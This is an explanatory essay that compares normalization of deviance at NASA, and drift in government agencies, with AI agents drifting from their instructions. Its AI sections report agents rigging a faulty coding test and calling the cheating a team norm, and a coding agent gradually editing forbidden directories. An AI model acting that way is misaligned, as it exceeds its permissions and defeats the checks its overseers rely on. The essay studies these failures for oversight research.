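# Normalization of deviance and mission drift in human organizations as analogues for drift in AI agents

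## What the terms mean and what the comparison has to show

Normalization of deviance occurs when a group gradually comes to treat a departure from its own standard as normal because earlier departures did no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term in her study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of thirty-three studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail.

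Normalization of deviance and mission drift describe how organizations end up far from their intended standards or goals, although nobody decided to abandon them. These ideas may also apply to AI agents, which are language models that take a series of actions with tools to complete a task. Some agents work for long stretches without a person watching. The comparison has to show whether these agents depart from their instructions the way organizations depart from their standards and, if so, whether the causes are the same or only the behavior looks similar.

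### Five terms for moving off course

A driver who rolls slowly through the stop sign at an empty junction every morning feels at first that it is wrong, but after a year it is just part of the drive to work. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind normalisation of deviance* (2017) uses everyday driving to show how the lack of bad outcomes reinforces trust in a habit until the driver stops assessing the risk. Vaughan uses the term a little more narrowly. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan (1997) uses "normalized" to mean that people first viewed a piece of information as a signal of potential danger and then, after consideration, reinterpreted it as acceptable. The comparison therefore has to look for both the initial alarm and the later acceptance.

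The other four terms are easy to run together, and a single town library can keep them apart.

Mission creep is the growth of an organization's tasks beyond its original mandate, whether or not those who gave the mandate approve. For example, a library set up to lend books has undergone mission creep if it adds tax advice, passport photographs and a warm room in winter, even if the town council is delighted with the new services.

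Mission drift is a shift in what an organization actually pursues, away from its stated purpose. Suppose a town founds a library for people who cannot afford books, and over the years the staff come to choose books and events for the members who donate. This drift can happen without the library taking on any new tasks.

Bureaucratic drift occurs when an agency's policy moves away from what the lawmakers who empowered it intended. For example, a council votes to waive library fines for poor families, but the library's managers design an application form so long that few families finish it.

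Goal displacement means treating a rule, a measure or the organization's survival as the end, when it was meant as a means. For example, a council judges its library by the number of loans, so the staff remove reference works that students need and stock thrillers instead.

In the last two cases the council is the principal, meaning the person or body an agency acts for. An AI agent has principals too, usually the user who set the task and the company that deployed the agent.

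### What normalization is not

Vaughan concluded that the Challenger launch decision was a mistake rather than misconduct. She recalled for Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that it had first looked to her like a typical case of misconduct. Her starting point was what sociologists call the "amoral calculator" model, a natural suspicion after a disaster, in which somebody knows the rule, weighs the disadvantages of following it and chooses to break it. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she then found in the archive that actions she had taken for rule violations complied fully with NASA's rules, with waivers signed and recorded. The people involved were conforming, and only an outsider, or the same people after the accident, would call what they did deviant.

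Knowledge of the rule cannot be what separates calculated violations from normalized ones. Banja (2010), in *The normalization of deviance in healthcare delivery*, describes nurses whose hospital required a colleague to watch them discard leftover medicine and to enter a second password as witness. Busy and resentful of the implied suspicion of theft, the nurses shared passwords and entered both themselves, though they knew the rule. It is more useful to ask whether the group still regards the act as deviant. People who calculate have a reason to hide what they do, whereas people who have normalized it will do it in front of a student. Banja describes a surgeon who twice touched an instrument to his face mask and carried on operating. A nurse later told a puzzled student that it was no big deal because antibiotics would take care of it. The patient recovered, and outcomes like that keep a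 practice going.

Normalization also differs from a single large error, though one accident can involve both. In a case on which Banja served as an expert witness, an anesthesiologist switched off a ventilator for what should have been a few seconds so that a surgeon could take an x-ray, then mistakenly left it off. That single error happened under a standing unsafe condition. Somebody had already set the operating room's alarms to stay suspended indefinitely, possibly because the staff found the beeping annoying, so nothing alerted the anesthesiologist. The patient never recovered.

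The same distinctions apply to AI agents. Agent drift is a lasting change in an agent's conduct, as its work proceeds, away from its instructions or intended values. An agent that deletes the wrong database on its third action has made a large error, and one that rigs a test at the first opportunity has broken a rule, but neither act alone is drift.

### How an AI agent runs

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. To turn the model into an agent, developers connect it to ordinary software that runs it in a loop. The software gives the model instructions and a list of tools. The model writes out an action, such as a request to open a file. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model then writes the next action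 based on everything so far.

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), for example, studies AI agents in a simulated stock market. A standing instruction, the system prompt, makes the agent a portfolio manager and gives it a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each turn of the loop represents one trading quarter, in which the agent receives new prices and uses its tools to buy and sell. It can still see the record of its earlier trades in each new quarter.

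That accumulated text is the context, which is everything the model has available when it acts, including its instructions and the record of its earlier actions. The context has a maximum length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and long tasks can reach it. A common solution is to replace the older part with a summary, often written by the model itself. Some software keeps the original instructions word for word and summarizes only the history. If the summary also covers the instructions, "change no more than 100 lines, without exception" can become "keep changes small", and no later step can recover the 100-line limit.

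Many agents also have stored memory, meaning notes, summaries or past solutions that they save and read in later tasks. An agent can save a workaround from one task and treat it as established practice in the next.

The weights, meanwhile, normally stay fixed during a run. This matters a great deal for the analogy. A nurse who has shared passwords for a year has changed, and would carry the habit to another ward. An agent in mid-run has the same weights as at the start, so any drift within the run has to come through the text it reads: its context, its stored memory, or files and messages in its surroundings. If an operator clears all of that and starts again from the original instructions, the drift should disappear. (A developer may later train a new model on records of old runs, which would change the weights, but that happens between runs.)

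Goal drift is the part of agent drift that concerns the agent's goal, and researchers measure it as departure from the goal in the agent's instructions. Arike and colleagues illustrate the broader problem with a coding agent that is allowed to edit only certain files. It keeps to those files at first, then gradually starts changing files in forbidden directories. Arike and colleagues judge agents by behaviour alone and make no claims about what happens inside the model, which seems the right way to use the word "drift" generally.

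### The arithmetic of the moving baseline

One mechanism runs through most of these terms. A moving baseline means judging each new step against the last accepted step instead of the original standard. Suppose an office sets a limit of 100 on something, say dollars for a client dinner, and a reviewer approves any request that exceeds the last approved one by no more than 2%. The first approval can reach 102, the next 104.04, and after n steps the highest amount the reviewer can approve is

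100 × 1.02^n

Suppose the original limit is 100 and a reviewer allows each step to exceed the last approved value by 2%. The approved value can about double by step 35, reach about 269 by step 50, and exceed seven times the original limit by step 100. A reviewer who applies the same 2% tolerance to the original limit never approves more than 102. The two reviewers are equally strict about the size of a step and differ only in the baseline they measure it from.

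These figures are upper limits, not forecasts. If half of the fifty steps go up by 2% and half go down by 2%, the office ends at about 99, close to where it began. A moving baseline allows drift, but drift in one direction requires steady pressure, such as a deadline, a budget or a reward for finishing. Vaughan describes the resulting decisions as individually "routine" and "unremarkable", with a "cumulative directionality" that the participants saw only in hindsight.

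The process needs three conditions at once. People must judge each step by precedent, bad outcomes must be rare or delayed, and nobody may compare current practice with the original standard of 100, since a single honest comparison would show how far it has moved. When bad outcomes are rare, a clean record is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If every step over the limit carries a 1 in 100 chance of visible harm, a series of fifty still passes without incident about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605).

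This last condition looks least secure in an AI agent. No organization rereads its founding rules before every decision, but an agent whose software keeps the instructions intact has them in its input at every step. The baseline could still move, because the instruction may be one sentence above a hundred pages of precedent, and its presence in the context doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Only experiments can show how much it still influences what the agent does.

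Organizations ought to relax a rule that proves needlessly strict, but from the inside this looks much like normalization of deviance. Barkett and colleagues propose a partial way to tell the two apart in AI companies' safety policies. They would expect revisions that reflect learning to follow new safety information, and revisions that reflect normalization to follow competitors' moves. The equivalent test for an agent is whether it learned something that justified a larger step, or relied only on the previous step having gone through.

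### Three tests for whether a mechanism carries over

Vaughan built her theory by comparing similar events in very different settings, and her rules for doing this guard well against loose analogy. She explains each case in its own terms before comparing it with others, because it may not be an example of what the researcher thought. She then looks for equivalent structures and processes, giving the differences as much attention as the similarities. Three tests follow from this approach.

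The test of parts is whether the causal parts of the mechanism exist in the agent. In structural secrecy, for example, division of labour and layered reporting keep people from seeing what others in the organization know, even though no one is hiding it. A single agent with its full record in view has no such layers, but a team of agents that exchange summaries might.

The test of signs is whether the mechanism leaves the same observable signs. For a moving baseline, these would be small steps in one direction, open records, and justifications that cite earlier acceptances. Signs alone can mislead, because an agent may stray further as its context grows even when precedent plays no part, simply because the instruction loses influence in a long text. A researcher could separate the two causes by replacing the record of earlier oversteps with neutral material of the same length.

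The test of remedies is whether what works on the mechanism in organizations also works on agents. In Vaughan's account, dismissing or moving staff would not have prevented another accident, because new people in the same positions would face the same forces. If wiping an agent's context cures its drift, the cause was in the record of the run, and the analogy with organizations is weaker than it seemed.

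A recent experiment shows how the tests can give different results. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, used 420 teams of three AI agents to examine a theory from criminology that people learn rule-breaking and its justifications from their associates. Every agent had a coding task with one faulty test that honest code could not pass. A scripted teammate then said that it had cheated and that everyone does it, said that it had honestly reported the fault, or stayed silent.

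With a silent teammate, 62.9% of the agents cheated, compared with 66.2% after the cheating message and 55.7% after the honest one. The first difference is small, and it came only from models that did not already lean firmly one way. The change in language was larger. Among agents that cheated, claims that cheating was normal rose from 3.4% to 13.7%, and agents often presented it as the team's norm. So a teammate's message can influence agents, and a characteristic sign of normalization appears. Criminological theory predicted that the remedy, monitoring, would reduce forbidden discussion of the tasks, but such discussion doubled when the researchers told teams that a human auditor reviewed the chat. None of this amounts to drift, since a single message supplied the justification and each agent had at most twenty turns. But it does show that a mechanism can pass one test and fail another,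 so a general verdict on "the analogy" would be of little use.

### Who is drifting, the agent or its supervisors?

Suppose an agent asks for permission before it edits files outside its project. In the first week, its supervisor reads each request and refuses a third of them. By the third month, the supervisor approves everything within seconds. The agent now makes more edits outside its project, and a chart of them would look like agent drift, but the agent may be making the same requests as on the first day. If so, the supervisor has become more tolerant, which is normalization of deviance in its original, human form, except that the behavior being tolerated is an AI system's.

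The companies that build AI can also drift, and Barkett and colleagues see four mechanisms at work there: production pressure, false assurance from prior success, structural secrecy, and erosion of independent oversight. They concede that the evidence is consistent with normalization but does not prove it. Even if they are right, their account would not show whether an agent departs from its instructions during a run.

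An investigator can find out whether the supervisor or the agent has changed by testing each separately. To test the supervisor, the investigator can present some requests from the first week again, mixed in with new ones, and see whether the refusals return. To test the agent, the investigator can give it the same task twice, once with a fresh context and once with the record of three months' work, and compare what it asks for. In practice both may change together, because each approval stays in the agent's context or stored memory as text, and a lenient supervisor's decisions become precedents for the agent's next request.

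## Accident investigations of Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost two space shuttles with their crews, Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003. In both cases, the design rules forbade the fatal defect, engineers had recorded it for years, and managers had signed papers accepting it. The investigators published much of that paperwork, so readers can check Vaughan's theory of normalization against the records of Challenger, the accident she studied, and Columbia, which happened after she had set out the theory.

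### The joint and its two rings

The two solid-fuel boosters that lifted the shuttle off the pad were built from steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint between segments. The primary ring was meant to hold back the burning gas, the secondary ring was its backup, and putty shielded both from the heat. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings, much less burn them. The original standard therefore allowed no erosion.

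Trouble with the joint began before the first flight. In 1977 Thiokol tested the strength of a steel case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the working pressure. The steel held, but the two sides of the joint bent apart instead of together, by up to 0.052 inches at the primary ring. Thiokol did not expect this to cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". In January 1978 and January 1979 he drafted memos of protest for his branch chief to sign, but the commission found no reply to either.

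In November 1980 NASA listed the joint as a part that had a backup but whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Marshall changed the listing in December 1982 to show no backup, after tests had shown that the secondary ring could lose contact once the motor reached about 40 percent of its maximum pressure. The program's rules required redundancy, so the joint now needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed one on March 28, 1983, a week before the next launch. Two other officials told the commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead. Weeks denied this and recalled that people in the program had considered the booster one of their least worrisome parts.

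### From zero erosion to a tolerance

Hot gas first eroded an O-ring in flight on the shuttle's second mission, in November 1981. The erosion was 0.053 inches deep, and the joint was at 70°F. Nobody reported it at the top-level readiness review for the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

It was also the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring in a field joint, the kind of joint that workers assembled at the launch site and that failed on Challenger. This complicates the simple picture of a moving baseline. NASA and Thiokol changed how much damage they were willing to accept, but the damage to field joints did not increase steadily from flight to flight. The worst case came first, and later cases appeared on some flights and not others.

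Flight 41-B returned in February 1984 with burned O-rings in a field joint and in the nozzle joint. Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber from a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch, which left a margin of about 5.5 percent. On that basis, the top-level review cleared the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

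Part of the damage came from a leak test before each launch, in which technicians pressurized the space between the two rings. Putty could hide a bad ring at low pressure, so NASA raised the test pressure in steps. The air then blew holes in the putty, and hot gas later reached the rings through them. Rings in the nozzle joints were damaged on 12 percent of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, 56 percent at 100, and 88 percent at 200. Engineers at both organizations knew about the connection, but they preferred a ring that had passed its leak test and might burn a little to one that might never have sealed.

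In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan describes a five-step cycle that the people responsible for the joint repeatedly went through. The commission's documents contain three clear examples.

| Step | After flight 41-B (February 3, 1984; 57°F) | After flight 51-C (January 24, 1985; 53°F) | After flight 51-B (April 29, 1985; 75°F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger signal | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Soot past the primary ring in two field joints; heat reaches a secondary ring | A nozzle primary ring loses 0.171 inches and never seals; the secondary loses 0.032 |
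| Official acknowledgement | Problem report; a "technical issue" at the top review | Urgent order to review every case of erosion | Formal constraint on launches |
| Review | At most 0.090 inches expected; ring seals at 0.095 | Cold makes leakage past the ring more likely; the next flight could do the same | Leak check at 100 pounds per square inch had missed a bad ring |
| Official acceptance | March 30, 1984 | February 21, 1985 | Waiver for each flight |
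| Next launch | April 6, 1984 | April 12, 1985 | July 29, 1985 |

Each round of review left a document that the next could cite. After flight 51-C, Thiokol wrote its fullest analysis so far. The version sent to the shuttle projects office at Marshall was eighteen pages long, but headquarters received only one page. That page described the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy" and referred to the review for flight 41-C a year earlier. It no longer mentioned temperature, and it cited redundancy even though Marshall had removed it from the official list more than two years before.

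Erosion of the ring on flight 51-B was nearly twice the supposed maximum of 0.090 inches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, explained that the limit applied only to a ring that had sealed, and this one never had. He may have been right about the cause, but Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked him why a failed analysis of the nozzle joint had not cast doubt on the similar analysis of the field joint. The briefing for the top-level review on July 2, 1985, covered the failure and attributed it to the leak check, but did not mention that the erosion far exceeded the predicted maximum, which a newer model had lowered to 0.070 inches.

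Marshall's launch constraint should have stopped flights until somebody either solved the problem or gave sufficient reason to think it would not recur. Mulloy, who had imposed the constraint, waived it for six consecutive flights before Challenger and then for Challenger itself. He thought a constraint required him to present the latest data at each readiness review. NASA's rules required Marshall to report such constraints to the program's managers at the next level, but they apparently never learned of this one. In December 1985, at Marshall's request, Thiokol proposed closing the problem in the tracking system while its task force was still looking for a repair. When the commission asked Brian Russell, who had written the proposal, why he wanted to close it, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." An entry on January 23, 1986, marked the problem closed, which Mulloy said was an error,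 and Challenger flew five days later.

### The night before the launch

A bench test in June 1985 had made Thiokol's engineers worry about cold. They squeezed an O-ring between metal plates, then separated the plates at roughly the rate at which a joint opens. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes. The forecast for the morning of January 28 was about 26°F, and the commission later estimated the joint temperature at 31°F. No shuttle had flown with a joint colder than 53°F.

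On the evening of January 27, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, told NASA by telephone that his engineers advised against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall recalled in testimony to the Rogers Commission that he had said he was somewhat appalled by Thiokol's reading of the data, but would not launch over the company's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old ones. Someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also left soot behind a primary ring. Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers who argued hardest for delay, replied that the cold flight had left far more soot, and that it was blacker. When others asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

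Thiokol's people left the call for half an hour. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager among them, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and the company recommended the launch. Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. He said that its people tried that night to prove that the motor would not work, but could not. He had not noticed the reversal at the time.

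Mulloy did not mention the argument to the shuttle program's manager when they spoke later that night. He believed that it was a matter for his own level, that it had been settled there, and that no launch rule had been broken.

### Culture, pressure and structural secrecy

Vaughan explains this history by three causes that combined. The work group that dealt with the joint had its own culture, in which each decision to accept damage became part of what a competent member knew. By 1985 the group was asking whether new damage fell within its "experience base", and hardly anyone in an official review asked why there was any damage. The same culture set the rules for argument, so Boisjoly's colleagues wanted numbers even though he had seen the soot himself.

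Production pressure pushed decisions toward accepting risk. NASA had picked Thiokol largely for its low cost, planned to reuse each steel case up to twenty times, and was trying to fly more often. Under such conditions, engineers can accept a risk without being ordered to. Grounding the fleet for a redesign required a stronger case than continuing to fly. Mulloy observed that with a limit of 53°F, NASA might not be able to launch until April.

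Structural secrecy kept the people at the top from correcting the group. Reviewers at each level condensed the material they received, reducing eighteen pages to one without needing to conceal anything.

Vaughan also draws a hopeful inference from the slowness of all this. A process that takes years offers many chances to step in.

### Feynman on the "safety factor"

NASA's officials acknowledged the erosion but concluded from two measurements that the joint had a safety factor of three. The damage on flight 51-C was a third of the ring's radius deep, and in a test the ring failed only when the cut was a full radius deep.

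The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, called this a strange use of the term "safety factor". A safety factor is the load at which a structure fails divided by the load it has to carry. A bridge with a safety factor of three carries its ordinary traffic undamaged and could bear three times as much. If ordinary traffic cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. The rings were not supposed to erode, so any erosion showed that something was wrong, and its depth on one flight could not establish a margin for the next.

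Nobody understood why the damage varied, which weakened the argument. The model that predicted erosion was a curve fitted to scattered data, with some points at twice the fitted value and others at half. If erosion reached twice the predicted maximum of 0.090 inches, it would be 0.180 inches, far beyond the 0.095 inches at which the early test had shown that the O-ring still sealed.

Feynman then examined the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight. The original rule allowed a part to run for a given time only if two samples had each run twice as long without failing. After cracks appeared in turbine blades, the earliest at 1,375 seconds (in units adjusted for engine power), a new rule allowed blades to run up to that time. Defenders of the system went further and counted only a broken blade as a failure, which meant that no engine had ever failed and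 that cracks were a maintenance problem.

### Foam becomes a maintenance matter

Falling foam went through the same reclassification. The shuttle's external tank held liquid hydrogen and oxygen at hundreds of degrees below zero, and a coat of foam kept ice from forming on it. Loose pieces could hit the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, whose heat-resistant covering was so delicate in places that a thumbnail could mark it. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the design rules prohibited debris from the critical zone of the tank, apart from normal wear of the insulation through heating. They required the covering to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a US penny dropped from just over a foot.

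The first flight, in April 1981, broke the rule. NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles, and engineers said they would have had trouble clearing the flight if they had known what the tank would shed. Photographs later showed foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions that NASA had pictures of. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam, shaped by hand, where the orbiter's forward struts met the tank.

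A 19-by-12-inch piece of foam came off that ramp in June 1983. NASA logged the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", so someone had to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. The orbiter's managers repaired the tiles and closed the anomaly, but their paperwork did not address why the foam had come off.

NASA could still react strongly. In December 1988, debris from a booster struck Atlantis, and on the flight's second day, mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm. The orbiter landed with 707 marks and one tile missing. A thick aluminum plate happened to lie under the gap, and the commander later told the board that the heat might otherwise have burned through.

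During the 1990s NASA began to describe foam loss in milder terms. In 1990 it started calling foam loss a "turnaround" issue, meaning repair work between flights. In 1992 it launched a mission for the first time with the previous foam anomaly still open. That June a 26-by-10-inch piece of foam came off the ramp, and inspectors found the largest area of tile damage in the shuttle's history. One NASA office called it an "accepted flight risk", but another said it was not a safety issue. By 1993 reviewers were closing foam anomalies as "in-family", which NASA defined as problems already experienced, analyzed and understood. The definition could also extend to performance outside the limits once the program approved it, which came close to making the moving baseline written policy.

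The next large loss came on October 7, 2002, when a piece of foam from the left bipod ramp hit one of Atlantis's boosters. A working group recommended logging the loss as an anomaly, as NASA had done after every other bipod loss it had noticed. Managers instead asked for a study and let two more missions fly before the study was due. At the readiness review on October 31, a slide listed as a reason to fly the fact that foam had never caused "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights.

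NASA's safety office also estimated that the ramp area had a 99 percent chance of keeping its foam. The calculation covered 61 flights and treated the left and right ramps alike, although nobody had ever seen the right one lose foam. One loss in 122 ramps is a rate of just under 1 percent, which would explain the 99 percent estimate. The board counted seven losses from the left ramp in 72 flights with adequate pictures, or about 10 percent. At that rate, the chance of at least one more loss in the two flights was 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent.

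*Columbia's Last Mission* (NASA, 2013) reports that a piece of foam 21 to 27 inches long and 12 to 18 inches wide broke away 81.7 seconds after Columbia's launch on January 16, 2003. The foam damaged the left wing, and the orbiter broke up on its return on February 1.

Engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch but could not tell how bad the damage was. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced three separate requests for pictures of the orbiter in space, which the military might have provided. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, looked for an official requirement behind the requests, found none, and had the inquiry to the military stopped. The engineers assessing the damage then had to prove it was dangerous without the pictures that could have shown it. Lund's team had faced the same reversed burden of proof in 1986.

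A week after the Columbia accident, the Los Angeles Times' *Scrutiny on NASA Decision Process* quoted the shuttle program's manager, Ron Dittemore, as saying that the foam loss of October 2002 had raised no alarm about safety and "represented a turnaround processing issue". He did not sound as if he were admitting to a broken rule, because his program considered that the proper category for foam loss.

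### What the board compared and what it recommended

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint, appointed new directors at three of its centers and created a safety office at headquarters, but did not give the office the direct authority over safety that the Rogers Commission had recommended. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that by 2003 the old problems had returned, including weak concern about departures from expected performance, a "silent" safety program and schedule pressure. This is some evidence for Vaughan's view that replacing people does not remove the pressures they work under. However, the shuttle's budget also lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in the decade before Columbia, which may partly explain why the problems returned.

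According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents, so the chapter's agreement with her theory is not independent support. The foam history is better evidence because it rests on flight records and review documents.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly, and have the sole power to grant waivers. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint under this arrangement. The design addresses two of Vaughan's causes by taking the decision away from the work group and shielding the people who make it from production pressure.

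It is hard to say whether NASA's reforms after Columbia worked. The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew, but at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, a run of 22 safe flights would happen about two times in three with no improvement ((111/113)²² ≈ 0.68). Critics of NASA's return to flight, in a text that SpaceRef published, saw the old pattern in that effort too. They wrote that mandatory requirements became goals when they proved difficult, and that a "best-effort" counted as meeting them. They warned that this taught everyone that nothing was mandatory.

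### Other explanations of the same records

The Rogers Commission held managers more responsible than Vaughan does. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission believed that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and that they neither told their superiors nor acted promptly. What happened to the launch constraint supports this view. But in August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a detailed history of the erosion and advised that it was safe to keep flying. The commission itself judged that history detailed enough to require repairs before the next flight. The House Committee on Science and Technology inferred in its own inquiry that the root of the accident was years of poor technical judgment, and that the commission had overemphasized poor communication.

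The documents fit Vaughan's account more closely, though not perfectly. She emphasizes conformity to rules, but Marshall failed to report a launch constraint as the rules required. The work group was also divided. Boisjoly warned in July 1985 that a similar failure in a field joint could kill a crew. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report that October with the word "HELP!" and later told colleagues that the company should ship no more motors. Normalization describes the official position in 1985 better than the private beliefs of the engineers who worked most closely with the hardware. Still, some of those engineers had helped to form that position. Boisjoly's own chart on the evening before the launch included the reasons for continuing to fly under normal conditions.

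William Starbuck and Frances Milliken proposed a simpler mechanism in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds until Something Breaks* (1988), eight years before Vaughan's book. They argued that repeated success makes people more confident of the next success. Engineers build in margins, managers trim whatever looks excessive, and the trimming continues until something fails. This account requires only that people with different responsibilities learn from a misleading record, not that a group redefines danger. It fits the slide about 112 flights well but the O-rings less well, because the joint kept its basic design from 1981 to 1986 while NASA adjusted its limit for acceptable damage. The two explanations overlap too much for these cases to provide a clear test between them.

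Hindsight is a more serious problem, since everyone who reads these files knows how they end. Temperature is the best example. On the last evening the managers compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings, and they saw no pattern. The commission added the undamaged flights. Field joints had suffered on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be

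C(7,4) / C(24,4) = 35 / 10,626, or about 1 in 300.

However, all four cold flights also came after NASA had raised the leak-check pressure in the field joints to 200 pounds per square inch. Of the fifteen flights with that pressure, six had field-joint damage, and the same calculation for those flights gives 15 / 1,365, or 1 in 91. The pattern is still there but weaker, and an analyst in January 1986 would first have had to pick temperature out of many possible causes. This partly supports Vaughan's response to the problem of hindsight, which is that the signals were mixed, weak or routine when they arrived. It does not justify leaving out the undamaged flights, whose temperatures were on file.

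Investigators open an organization's files after a disaster, so those files cannot show how often accepted anomalies lead to one. Feynman's study of the shuttle's engines is the nearest thing here to a control, because it found a similar loosening of rules in a part that had not failed. Investigators can therefore find such loosening even where there has been no accident, and it does not reliably lead to one.

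A case reconstruction can show that a process took place, for example that reviewers in 1985 justified a flight by citing a decision from 1984. It can also rule out explanations. The August briefing, for instance, rules out the idea that headquarters knew nothing about the erosion. But a case reconstruction cannot show how often the process occurs, or that Challenger would have survived without one of Vaughan's causes. Those questions need comparisons across many organizations, or experiments such as the later ones on how people judge near misses. NASA could not repeat 1985 without the earlier waivers, whereas a researcher can rerun an AI agent with part of its record removed.

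## Theory and histories of how delegated agencies leave their mandates

Vaughan's theory explains how the people responsible for the booster joint came to accept damage. But NASA also had principals, since Congress paid for the shuttle and presidents appointed the agency's leaders, and neither corrected the agency. Political scientists and sociologists have long asked why principals lose control of the agencies they create. Most of the agencies they studied never had a disaster, so this work avoids one weakness of accident files.

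### Why delegation leaves room for drift

A legislature sets up an environmental agency because its members can't work out how much soot a power station may emit. Within a few years the agency's staff know far more about soot than any legislator, and they can present the policy they prefer as the one the evidence requires. The law they work under is also incomplete, because nobody can list every case in advance and legislators who disagree often settle on vague wording. Correcting the agency takes hearings, staff time and perhaps a new law.

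McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party arranges for another to act on its behalf but cannot enforce the promise perfectly and at no cost. The principal is the coalition that passed the law, whose members may want different things. The paper is concerned with bureaucratic drift rather than laziness, and a drifting agency may work very hard on a policy the coalition did not choose.

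In a 1987 article, the same three authors argued that administrative procedures help politicians steer agencies without watching them. The 1989 article adds that politicians often cannot undo an agency's departure from its mandate even when they see it immediately.

### Three vetoes and one agency

McCubbins and colleagues draw their model in two dimensions, such as how much pollution to abate and how far to favor established factories over new ones, but one dimension is enough to show the logic. In a simple example, the strictness of a pollution rule runs from 0 to 10. The House of Representatives prefers 3, the Senate 5 and the President 6. Each judges a policy only by its distance from its own preference, and a new law needs the consent of all three. (The model ignores Congress's power to override a veto.) They have agreed on a law at 4.5, but the agency that must carry it out would prefer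 8.

Suppose the agency writes rules that set policy at 6. The House and the Senate are both worse off than under the bargain of 4.5 and would like to return to it. But 6 is the President's ideal policy, so the President will veto any bill that changes it. The rules therefore stand, even though everyone knows what the agency has done.

The agency gains nothing by going further. If it goes to 7, all three bodies will want a lower number, and the President will accept anything between 5 and 7. They will settle between 5 and 6, because all three prefer 6 to anything higher.

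| Agency sets policy at | Where a new law can land | Can the original 4.5 come back? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | No new law passes | No |
| 6 | No new law passes | No |
| 7 | 5 to 6 | No |
| 7.5 | 4.5 to 6 | Only at the very edge of the range |
| 8 | 4 to 6 | Possibly |

So the principals have a chance of recovering their bargain only if the agency overshoots badly, and an agency that knows the principals' preferences will stop at 6.

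By the same reasoning, an agency that prefers 1 can safely move policy down to 3. The safe zone is the full range of the principals' preferences. If the three bodies had preferred 4, 4.5 and 5, the agency could have moved policy up by only half a point.

If a single principal who prefers 4.5 replaces the three bodies and can rewrite the mandate at will, it reverses any move it sees, so the agency can drift only unobserved. If the principal has a one-in-five chance of inspecting the agency each year, a policy of 6 will last five years on average before anyone notices. If the principal dislikes rewriting the mandate as much as it dislikes a policy 0.3 points from its preference, the agency can openly keep policy at 4.8 without being corrected. A user who can rewrite an AI agent's instructions is closer to this single principal than to the three bodies with vetoes.

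In the model, the agency moves once and the politicians respond once. Real agencies deal with the same committees for decades, and McCubbins and colleagues acknowledge that repeated dealings allow more complicated patterns. The model also leaves out the President's power to fire the heads of many agencies without asking Congress. If the President were the one who preferred 3, the agency's move to 6 might be reversed within a week. They therefore expect Congress to care more than the President about writing controls into the law.

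Their main case is clean air regulation. In 1970 Congress gave the new Environmental Protection Agency the job of regulating air pollution, with few procedural requirements. The courts then read into the program a duty to prevent "significant deterioration" of air quality, which mattered most where the air was still clean. McCubbins and colleagues argue that this changed the policy in a way the coalition behind the 1970 law had not anticipated, and that the House, the Senate and the President could not agree on any substantial amendment. In 1977 Congress instead changed the procedures, requiring the agency to keep a fuller written record and explain the basis of its decisions more clearly.

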